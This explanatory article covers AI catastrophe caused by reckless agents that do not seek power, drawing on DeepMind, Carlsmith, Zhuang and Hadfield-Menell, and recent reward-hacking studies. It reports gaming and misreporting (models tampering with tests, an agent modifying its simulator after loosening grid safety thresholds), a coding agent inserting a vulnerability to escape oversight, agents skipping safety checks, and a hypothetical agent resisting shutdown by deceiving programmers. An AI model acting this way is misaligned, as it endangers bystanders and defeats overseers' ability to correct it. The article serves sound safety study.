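# Catastrophe from reckless AI agents that do not seek power

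## What is a reckless AI catastrophe, and how does it differ from a takeover?

A reckless AI catastrophe is a disaster that an AI system causes while pursuing an ordinary goal, without trying to gain control over people. Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI is instead about takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society and hold it against human resistance.

Suppose a power company puts an AI system in charge of a regional grid and tells it to meet demand at the lowest cost. During a heat wave the cheapest electricity comes from far away, so the system runs long-distance lines and transformers above their rated load. Many transformers burn out, and replacements take months to arrive. Operators switch the system off within the hour, and it does nothing to stop them. By then hospitals and water pumps have no power, and thousands of people die over the following weeks.

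### Basic terms

The controller in this example is an agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction between steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses a similar notion, "agentic planning", in which a system uses a model of the world to form plans that serve its objectives and then acts on them. This condition is loose enough to include AlphaGo, a Go-playing program whose model of the world covers only the board.

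The controller's goal is misspecified, meaning it leaves out or distorts something its designers or users care about. Cost is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an agent optimises in place of what people want, which here is cheap, reliable electricity. The burnt-out transformers are a side effect, a change to the world that the goal neither requires nor rules out. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm. Examples include deleting the only copy of a database and releasing a pathogen.

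A reckless agent does serious damage in pursuit of its goal because it ignores the harm, fails to foresee it or knowingly risks it, but it does not plan to gain control over people. Power-seeking means acquiring resources, influence or freedom from correction because these help with almost any goal. In a takeover, AI systems strategically overcome human resistance to gain control that humans cannot reverse. Scheming means hiding misaligned aims (aims that conflict with what the designers intended) from overseers in order to pursue them later. The grid controller does not seek power and is not hiding any aims.

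### Three kinds of recklessness

An agent can be reckless through indifference, lack of foresight or gambling. An indifferent agent predicts the harm but gives it no weight. An agent without foresight does not predict the harm, or greatly underestimates its likelihood. A gambling agent judges the odds about right and gives the harm some weight, but goes ahead for too small a gain. To "foresee" a harm here means only that the agent's internal model predicts it. This is a working division for this discussion and does not come from the published schemes described below.

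A small calculation separates the three. Let the grid controller score each plan by

G − w × p × D

where G is the money the plan saves, D is the cost of a regional collapse, p is the controller's own estimate of the probability of collapse, and w is the weight it puts on a dollar of damage compared with a dollar saved. Say that overloading the lines saves $1 million a day, that a collapse would cost $200 billion, and that the true probability of collapse is 1 in 1,000 each day. A sound controller, with w = 1 and p = 0.001, sets an expected loss of $200 million against a saving of $1 million and leaves the lines alone.

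- The indifferent controller has w = 0 and overloads the lines whatever the odds.
- The controller without foresight has w = 1 but puts p at one in a million. Its expected loss shrinks to $200,000, and it overloads the lines.
- The gambling controller has the right p but a weight below 0.005. With w = 0.004 it counts the expected loss as $800,000, and it overloads the lines.

All three take the same action. If an agent repeats it every day for a year, the chance of at least one collapse is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. The difference between indifference and gambling shrinks as w approaches zero, but lack of foresight is distinct because better information would correct it and not the other two. Few real agents compute such a score explicitly, and Carlsmith does not require his planners to do so either. He counts a system as a planner if describing it as one with objectives predicts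 its behaviour well.

### Where published schemes draw the line

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes four areas of risk from highly capable general AI. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a mistake, the system causes such harm without knowing that it will. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

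Shah and colleagues define "knowing" broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an "intrinsic reason", meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that is therefore present in the system or its training. The system doesn't have to be able to put this factor into words, as long as researchers could detect it in the model's internal activations. An "extrinsic reason" lies in the system's surroundings. If an AI system jokes about death to a user at a funeral that nobody told it about, the harm is a mistake. They also give the example of an agent that overloads a power grid's transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance.

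By this test, indifference is a form of misalignment because the system itself predicts the harm. Most gambling is too, because the system estimates the odds. Only lack of foresight can be a mistake rather than misalignment, and it isn't always one. One of the paper's examples of misalignment is a trading system that training has selected to "honestly believe" that its insider trading is legitimate. A grid controller whose training had rewarded it for overlooking worn equipment would also be misaligned.

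A mistake must also come from a sequence of outputs short enough for the surroundings to stay roughly constant. An agent that drains an aquifer over ten years without detecting the damage is closer to a structural risk, which Shah and colleagues describe as slow enough to give people plenty of time to respond. They present their four risk areas as overlapping and incomplete, so a case that is hard to classify does not refute the scheme.

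The paper judges severe harm from mistakes much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, and leaves mistakes out of the rest of its analysis. It allows for two exceptions, military applications and research that unknowingly produces a harmful technology. For instance, an agent might design a new compound without realising that it has destructive properties. Asking the agent about side effects would not help, because it would not know of any. The paper's judgement about mistakes covers only agents that lack foresight. Indifferent and gambling agents still fall under misalignment, where the paper's main concern is an agent that deceives its overseers.

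What Shah and colleagues call deceptive alignment is close to scheming as defined above. The system pursues a long-term goal that it knows differs from the one people want, and it deliberately disempowers humans to achieve that goal. An indifferent agent does not deliberately disempower humans. If an overseer asked it to list the main side effects of its plan, it would have no motive to lie, whereas a scheming agent might.

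Carlsmith classifies failures by what the system is trying to do. He first separates faulty objectives from faulty competence. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock has behaved in an unintended way, but he does not call it misaligned because its objective was right. He then separates power-seeking from other misaligned behaviour. He defines it as active efforts to gain and maintain power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the objectives. His example of misalignment without power-seeking is also an electrical grid. An AI system should supply towns A and B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to supply only town A in certain storms. This may do great harm, but Carlsmith regards it as much less dangerous than a power-seeking system.

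Carlsmith's reason is that the damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid being cleaned up. A system that seeks no power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people intervene. The argument holds up to a point, but it depends on how much power the system already has. A controller that runs a region's grid could kill thousands of people before anyone intervenes. The argument is also weaker where the damage spreads by itself. If a reckless agent released a pathogen, switching off the agent would not stop the pathogen from spreading. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses come closer to actively resisting, although they lack intelligence.

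Carlsmith also argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently advanced agent with a faulty objective will by default seek power too. This is his instrumental convergence hypothesis. If he is right, very capable agents will rarely be reckless without also seeking power. But the hypothesis applies only to systems with what he calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining power over people. He doubts that self-driving cars have this awareness, and an agent can run dangerous machinery without it.

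In its 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, DeepMind's safety team sorted ten accounts of how misaligned AI could lead to existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In eight, the catastrophe comes from a misaligned system that seeks power, and in the other two it comes from the interaction of many systems. In Andrew Critch's account, one of these two, automated companies compete to raise production until they have used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need. In the other, Paul Christiano's, AI systems optimise easily measured proxies until human values no longer shape where society is heading. The reviewers note that Christiano seems to have had power-seeking in mind, and that they removed it to get a distinct case. They also object that without an adversary it is harder to believe that people would fail to fix the problem.

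None of the ten accounts describes a single reckless agent that ends humanity's prospects by accident. The review covered only extinction and comparable outcomes, so this absence is informative about those but is much weaker evidence about disasters that kill thousands.

### Borderline cases

Recklessness and power-seeking can overlap, as when an agent takes extra computing power to finish a task. In a similar case that Carlsmith discusses, the system that favours town A tries to hack into more computing resources to better calculate how to get electricity there. That would be power-seeking, even though the purpose is mundane. Renting more capacity within an approved budget would be different, because the designers intended the agent to have that option. But seizing a few servers is much less than a takeover, especially if the agent gives them up when their owner wants them back. Carlsmith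 also describes agents that OpenAI trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. They learned to secure blocks and ramps, although the reward was only for hiding and finding, and they had no plan that concerned people. An agent can therefore seek power in a small way and still be reckless in the sense used here, if it has no plan to control people and the harm (say, a hospital whose records system loses its servers) is a side effect.

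When an agent disables a safeguard, how close the act comes to a takeover depends largely on what the safeguard was for. A protective relay on the grid shields equipment from overload. An agent that overrides the relay to keep electricity flowing is reckless, but the relay is only incidentally connected to human control. An off switch or a monitoring system exists so that people can correct the agent. Disabling either one frees the agent from correction, which is a form of power, even if the agent was only trying to finish its task. Shah and colleagues describe a graver case, in which training rewards a coding agent for the number of its changes that go live. The agent inserts a vulnerability into the code that later lets it deploy more changes without oversight, and they treat this as deceptive alignment. The log entry might look much the same in all these cases, so investigators would learn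 more from whether the agent concealed what it had done and whether it resisted when someone turned the safeguard back on.

Misuse is easier to separate from recklessness in principle, because the user wants the harm. Shah and colleagues count harm as a mistake only if the user neither asked for it nor intended it. Mixed cases arise when an agent overshoots a criminal's instructions. For example, an extortionist might tell an agent to lock one company's computers, and the agent might use a method that spreads to every hospital in the country. The attack on the company is misuse, and the further damage to the hospitals is due to recklessness. Making the agent more careful would not prevent the extortion. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

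### How much harm makes a catastrophe

OpenAI and the state of California have put very different figures on the worst harms from AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition comes from the version announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). In this report, "catastrophe" means harm on that scale, and extinction is named separately where it is meant. Shah and colleagues use "severe harm" for incidents that significantly harm humanity, but give no number. Carlsmith reserves "high-impact" for power-seeking that does more than $1 trillion of damage in total.

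California's lawmakers set a much lower threshold in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The codified version on CounselStack has the same figures. An accident that killed 60 people would meet California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

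The statute is also narrower because the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of several listed things, according to an analysis of the bill written for a California State Assembly committee before enactment. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists these as helping to make or release chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. The grid disaster described at the start would kill far more than 50 people, but the controller made no weapon, attacked no computer and did not evade its developer's control. Unless its conduct amounted to a serious crime, the disaster would seem to fall outside California's definition.

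## Why would a misspecified goal lead an agent to do damage it does not seek?

An agent can do damage it does not seek if its goal leaves out something people value and sacrificing that thing helps achieve the goal. In the grid example, the goal left out the condition of the transformers, and overloading them saved money. A controller that compared only a few plans might never have found this saving, but one that searched thoroughly would have.

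For this damage to occur, the omitted variable has to be connected to the goal. It may compete with the goal for a limited resource, as maintenance competes with profit for money, or the easiest plan for reaching the goal may happen to change it. The harder the agent optimises, the further it moves the variable from its normal value, as long as each further change still brings some gain.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early account of such side effects, describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path, and because the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designers could subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designers may not be able to list every such disruption. A goal that covers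 only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

Some of these disruptions could be improvements, but Amodei and colleagues expect them to be harmful on average. They reason that the world already reflects human preferences to some degree, so a random change is more likely to make it worse. This reasoning does not establish how large the side effects would be.

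The same paper treats unsafe exploration as a separate problem. Here the designers may have specified the right goal, but an agent that learns by trial and error tries an action whose results it cannot yet predict. A cleaning robot can usefully experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Such an agent is reckless because it lacks foresight, whereas a misspecified goal leads to harm even if the agent has learned everything about its surroundings.

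### When the loss has no limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically how bad the harm can get. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot optimises a proxy that counts only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Resources are limited, so once the robot has used up any slack, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy is as high as these limits allow.

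If this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

Reaching the floor is not always a disaster, and the paper's main theorem gives the condition under which it is. Let U(s) be the person's utility in state s, and let C(s) ≤ 0 express the resource limit. For any level of utility u, take the set of states in which

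C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u

Suppose that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy then eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also prove the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

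This example, which is not from their paper, illustrates the condition. A city lets an agent divide a budget of 9 units among roads, schools and one other service, but the agent's goal counts only roads and schools. An equal split would give each service 3 units. The agent instead moves towards giving roads and schools 4.5 units each and the other service nothing.

Suppose the other service is parks, and the benefit of each service is the square root of the spending on it. The equal split gives a total benefit of 3√3, or about 5.20, and the agent's split gives 2√4.5, or about 4.24, so residents lose about 18 per cent of the benefit. Suppose instead that the other service is drinking water, and the benefit of each service is the natural logarithm of the spending on it. As spending on water approaches zero, its benefit falls without limit, and no amount of spending on roads can make up for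 the loss.

| Spending on the omitted service | Spending on roads and on schools (each) | Total benefit, square root (parks) | Total benefit, logarithm (water) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5.20 | 3.30 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.00 | 2.77 |
| 0.01 | 4.495 | 4.34 | −1.60 |
| 0.0001 | 4.49995 | 4.25 | −6.20 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 4.24 | falls without limit |

When the agent cuts water from 0.01 to 0.0001 units, its own score rises by about 0.002 and residents lose 4.6.

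The water example meets the theorem's condition if we measure each service by the logarithm of its spending. Total benefit is then the sum of the three measures. No measure can exceed ln 9, about 2.2, so if the total is at least u, each measure must be at least u − 4.4. The set of outcomes with a total of at least u is therefore bounded. As spending on water approaches zero, its measure falls without limit, whereas the benefit from parks cannot fall below zero.

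Whether a misspecified goal leads to catastrophe depends on whether the good it omits is essential, meaning that no amount of other goods can compensate for losing it. Real losses are finite, but a city without drinking water would lose almost everything its residents care about. A warehouse agent that neglects the building's appearance is a nuisance, while a grid controller that neglects transformers is dangerous because hospitals and water pumps depend on them.

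Optimising an incomplete proxy can also do good at first. If the city had started with 7 units for parks and 1 each for roads and schools, moving money out of parks would have raised the total from 4.65 to 5.20 before further cuts lowered it to 4.24. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar pattern in a model of content recommendation, where the proxy counts advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls quickly. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that a goal is safe to optimise further.

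The theorem holds whatever algorithm the robot uses, but its other assumptions are strong. The proxy never changes and has no stopping point, and the robot is free to alter the attributes that the proxy omits. The proxy also gives those attributes a weight of exactly zero, and the unlimited loss depends on this. Suppose the city's agent instead maximises

ln(roads) + ln(schools) + w × ln(water)

where w is the weight on water. It then spends 9w/(2 + w) on water. With w = 0.1 that comes to 0.43 units, 86 per cent less than the equal split, and residents' total benefit is 2.06. With w = 0.01 it comes to 0.045 units, and the total is −0.11. Even a slight concern for water puts a limit on the loss, although a city that cut its spending on water by 86 per cent could still suffer a catastrophe.

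### How much the designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that repairing a sufficiently capable agent's goal by adding more of what people value would take an impractical amount of information. They study goals that score outcomes and ignore the actions that produced them. With such a goal, a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But the agent may reach that outcome by extreme means that the designer never considered.

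They measure the information in bits that the proxy carries about people's true preferences. Under their assumptions, an agent that fully optimises its proxy can perform safely only if

bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the average chance, across the environments a capable agent might face, that it could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. The outcome used is the one for which this chance is highest. D compares the required standard of safety with the result of optimising an arbitrary goal, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. In a complicated environment p is tiny, because almost any fully specified future will turn out to be unattainable. The designer therefore has to identify an enormous number of alternative acceptable outcomes.

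Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The risk of a catastrophic blackout grows even though both measures look good. The designer could forbid either trick after discovering it, but could not list all such tricks in advance.

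The argument's weakest assumptions are about generalisation. The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the agent can still need just as much instruction. But people apply broad principles, such as not risking lives to improve a statistic, to situations that have little else in common. An agent that had learned such principles might need much less instruction than the bound implies. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training a system before they deploy it, and that the deployed system is then not explicitly optimising its proxy.

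### Experiments with flawed proxies

Researchers have tested what happens when they optimise language models against a flawed score, though they have mostly measured the quality of the answers rather than damage to anything else. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this process using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on the gold model's preferences, then optimised against the proxy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, the gold score first rose as optimisation moved the model's answers away from those of the original model, and later declined. The initial rise followed the square root of the KL divergence, a statistic that measures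 how far the answers had moved.

Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models to find out how much extra feedback would help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. More feedback makes a proxy safer to optimise, but with steeply diminishing returns. The study measured the height of the peak, not how far the score fell afterwards.

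Optimising a flawed proxy does not always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Each of its values is wrong, but it still ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation encourages. The paper cites a theoretical analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and later recover.

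In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 test examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088. On a set of 320 examples tested before and after training, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4. As its accuracy fell, its answers became longer and more lawyerly, with more citations and legal jargon.

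For coding agents, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. An agent can pass by tampering with the tests or by writing code that handles only the tested cases. Both are forms of reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is set. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and the behaviour carried over to a different set of coding problems. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two sibling models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks using tools. R1-Zero, which had undergone reinforcement learning, cheated substantially more often. A comparison of one pair of models cannot rule out other causes, but the result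 agrees with the training experiments.

These experiments are good evidence that optimising a flawed score more strongly can make the true result worse. They are weaker evidence about side effects, because an agent that cheats on a test can corrupt the measurement without harming a bystander. In Marklund and colleagues' grid example, the agent corrupts the measurement and also harms a bystander.

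### Do language models already know what the goal leaves out?

The robot with the box has no information about the value of vases unless its designers include that value in the reward. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast body of human writing. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such models are much less likely to exploit a poorly worded goal.

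Thorstad takes his test case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives every living human tumours, because this is the fastest way to run medical trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it had this goal, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, it refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives. He accepts that simple systems can pursue flawed goals destructively. One simulated agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible and then deforested new environments. But he expects such errors to become rarer as training covers a wider range of situations.

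This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes an agent has a perfectly literal goal and no other values. In the city example, it is a reason to think that w is above zero, but it does not show that w is high enough. Thorstad is also arguing mainly against the claim that AI systems will seek power to the point of disempowering humanity, and he says nobody has shown misalignment on that scale. A much smaller defect could cause a reckless catastrophe if an agent gave too little weight to one essential thing and its job put that thing at risk.

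His conversation with GPT-4o also shows only what the model said when he asked, and models sometimes describe the right behaviour and then do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task instead of solving it. The same models showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed such strategies when asked, so their problem was not a failure to understand the instructions.

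Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching a value directly would protect it from later training. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model, to follow a constitution, a written set of principles that included never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning in coding environments where cheating earned reward, and gave the models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution could not pass. The original model cheated on 3 per cent of one set of these tasks before the coding training and on 38 per cent afterwards. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it during the coding training did not reduce the cheating.

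The constitution did have some lasting effect. On short written tasks unlike the coding exercises, the models that had learned it still cheated less than the original model after the same reinforcement learning. But on one of the coding benchmarks, they had cheated about as often as the original model even before any training rewarded cheating. The result may not carry over to larger models with more thorough training. Cheating on a programming test is also a minor offence, and a model that gives up a rule against it might still hold firmly to a rule against killing people.

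A misspecified goal can come from an agent's own notes as well as from its training. *The Memory Trap* (2026) examines agents that write notes during one task and use them in later ones. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", the agents usually recorded speed as a standing goal, and only 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the task at hand. These standing goals led agents to skip safety checks. The instruction was reasonable for the original task but became a misspecified goal when the agent applied it to others.

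In a related test from the same study, users asked agents to stop requesting confirmation during routine clean-up work. The researchers then put the agents in test scenarios with much higher stakes. Without notes, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1 per cent of the time, which suggests that both models could recognise the danger. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions 66 to 81 per cent of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 35 to 58 per cent of the time. The notes also led agents to skip optional safety checks that they could have run without interrupting anyone.

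## Could an agent consume resources without limit?

An agent can have a modest goal and still have no reason to stop working on it. The flawed goals described so far left out something people value, such as drinking water, but a goal can also leave out any limit on effort. An agent that maximises its chance of success will then use every resource it can get, until the resources run out or something stops it.

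### Why a bounded goal may have no stopping point

Nate Soares explained the problem in a talk he gave as executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. The transcript, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water long after the cauldron is full. Soares imagines that the broom runs a program whose score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program searches through possible actions and picks one with a high expected score.

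One problem is that the score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods or someone dies. Another is that the broom maximises its expected score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. Even when the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that it is full, it can use any spare resources to raise that probability slightly. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean a little above the brim, so the broom fetches another pail.

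The goal is bounded, because the broom does not earn a point for each pail. Unlike this goal, the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem always reward more of something. The broom still has no stopping point, because it can never be completely certain that it has met the goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses the same problem on a larger scale in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of one of its chapters, even an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips would never stop. Once it had apparently made ten, it would always gain more by checking the count again than by doing nothing. Bostrom calls the outcome "infrastructure profusion", where an AI system diverts most resources into infrastructure for its goal, at humanity's expense.

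A small calculation shows what a stopping point requires. Suppose a task has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and each unit of effort halves that chance. If each unit also costs the agent c, its score after n units is

1 − 0.01/2ⁿ − c × n

| Units of effort | Chance of failure | Score with no cost | Score with a cost of 0.001 a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.994 |
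| 2 | 0.25% | 0.9975 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.99875 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.999375 | 0.995375 |
| 10 | 0.00098% | 0.99999 | 0.98999 |

With no penalty for using resources, the agent never stops, although the tenth unit raises its chance of success by only about 0.00001. With a penalty of 0.001 per unit, the agent stops after the third unit, which adds 0.00125, because a fourth would add only 0.000625.

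Even a tiny penalty per unit of effort is enough to stop the agent here, because each unit is so effective. With a penalty of one-millionth, the agent stops after 13 units. But if the chance of failure falls more slowly, as 0.01/(1 + n), the agent stops after 2 units with a penalty of 0.001, after 99 with one-millionth, and after 3,161 with one-billionth. An agent will consume most when extra effort keeps helping a little, as it might when the agent guards against a long list of remote possibilities. Making success a thousand times more valuable has the same effect as dividing the penalty by a thousand, so the danger is greater with goals people consider very important.

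The cost term can be misspecified, for instance if it includes the agent's electricity bill but not the water the agent takes from a river.

Designers could also provide a stopping point by setting a deadline, or by telling the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99.5 per cent chance of success. Under the second rule, the agent in the table could stop after one unit, but it could also choose a more extravagant plan that met the standard. An agent that ends its work when the job looks finished, as many people do, does not have the broom's problem. The argument applies to thorough maximisers, and only experiments can show how closely trained agents resemble them.

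### Can runaway consumption stay free of power-seeking?

If Carlsmith's instrumental convergence hypothesis is right, a capable planner that consumes without limit is likely to seek power too. In the MIRI talk, Soares reasons similarly about the off switch. If the broom can predict that a shutdown would lower its expected score, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to the internet or deceiving its programmers.

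A cost term does not remove this incentive. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that people will switch off the agent in the table before it finishes. Preventing this would add almost 0.1 to its score, as much as 100 units of effort would subtract. So the agent, which stops taking precautions after three units, would use up to 100 to stay switched on if it understood that people might intervene and had some way to resist them.

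Bostrom's version of infrastructure profusion assumes a superintelligent system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences, according to a discussion of his argument published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Such a system can do enormous harm through a minor error in its goal because nobody can stop it. This makes his scenario a poor model of a reckless catastrophe, in which people can still intervene.

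Growth can also happen without a planner. Suppose a machine weighing one kilogram builds a copy of itself every day from the materials around it, and each copy does the same. After 10 days the machines weigh about a tonne, and after 30 days more than a million tonnes. They have no plan to control people and need no model of the world. They are not agents in the sense used here, but a reckless agent might design or release them, for example to expand production quickly.

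People who noticed these machines at one tonne would have 20 days to act before the total reached a million tonnes, or 20 hours if the machines doubled every hour. How fast the machines multiply relative to how fast people respond therefore matters more than whether anything resists.

A machine that can copy itself from whatever it finds would be hard to build, because it would have to gather and refine its own materials, make its own control circuits and supply its own energy. A machine that assembles copies from purchased parts is much easier to build, but it can't make more copies once deliveries stop. Engineers who want more factories therefore have little reason to build a self-sufficient machine. Living organisms can already reproduce using materials and energy from their surroundings, so a released pathogen is a more plausible form of blind growth than a runaway machine.

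### Runaway behaviour in simple tests

Language models have shown runaway behaviour in tests without any sign of seeking power. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, simple management tasks lasting 100 steps, and ran each task ten times with each model. At every step, the model saw the rules, the full history and its latest rewards, and replied with one or two numbers.

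Both models mostly succeeded at keeping a single quantity near a target, but they did worse with two independent quantities. Each quantity had a target of 100, and the model earned a point for each unit it added. If a quantity moved more than 10 units from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began adding ever larger amounts to the second quantity at step 31, going from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325. The quantity finished 10,978 above its target. By the paper's formula, the model gained 325 points for consumption at step 99 and lost 109,840 for the excess.

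In another task the models could divide up to 10 units at each step between two stores, with diminishing returns from each. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split but was putting all 10 units into one store by step 11. The stores ended at 1,076 and 154. The model's last addition earned about 0.9 points, while the penalty for imbalance was 460. An explicit hint about balancing the two stores improved performance but did not eliminate the failures.

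Unlike the broom, these models would have scored better by stopping. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to copy its own recent actions instead of following the instructions, or may fall back on a habit of maximising. If so, a clear limit in the goal is not enough, since the agent may lose track of it during a long task. But the researchers report no overall failure rates, and they found the patterns by inspecting logs. Newer and larger models may do much better. The test also had no supplier who might have questioned an order for 325 units.

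### Overusing a shared resource

In other experiments, agents share a resource that replenishes itself. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a language model fish the same lake. The stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons, so the five can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses. Two equivalent versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water.

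Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models for 12 simulated months. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, while several smaller models destroyed it in the first month. The researchers attribute most failures to agents being unable to work out the long-term effects of a large catch. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, and discussion between agents reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

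Newer models still fail when the resource is scarce. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a harsher version of the fishery. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round and drops out permanently if it cannot cover a shortfall from its savings. When the lake could feed everyone comfortably, 72.5 per cent of runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, compared with 20 per cent when the lake was shrinking.

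Rehm used two versions of the shrinking lake. In one, five agents could have survived by saving fish from the early rounds. In the other, the lake eventually yielded 28 units a round while five agents needed 35, so some had to leave or starve unless they had other reserves. When Rehm let agents write and vote on binding laws, the share of runs that lasted rose to 85 per cent with the plentiful lake, but only to 22.5 and 25 per cent with the two versions of the shrinking lake.

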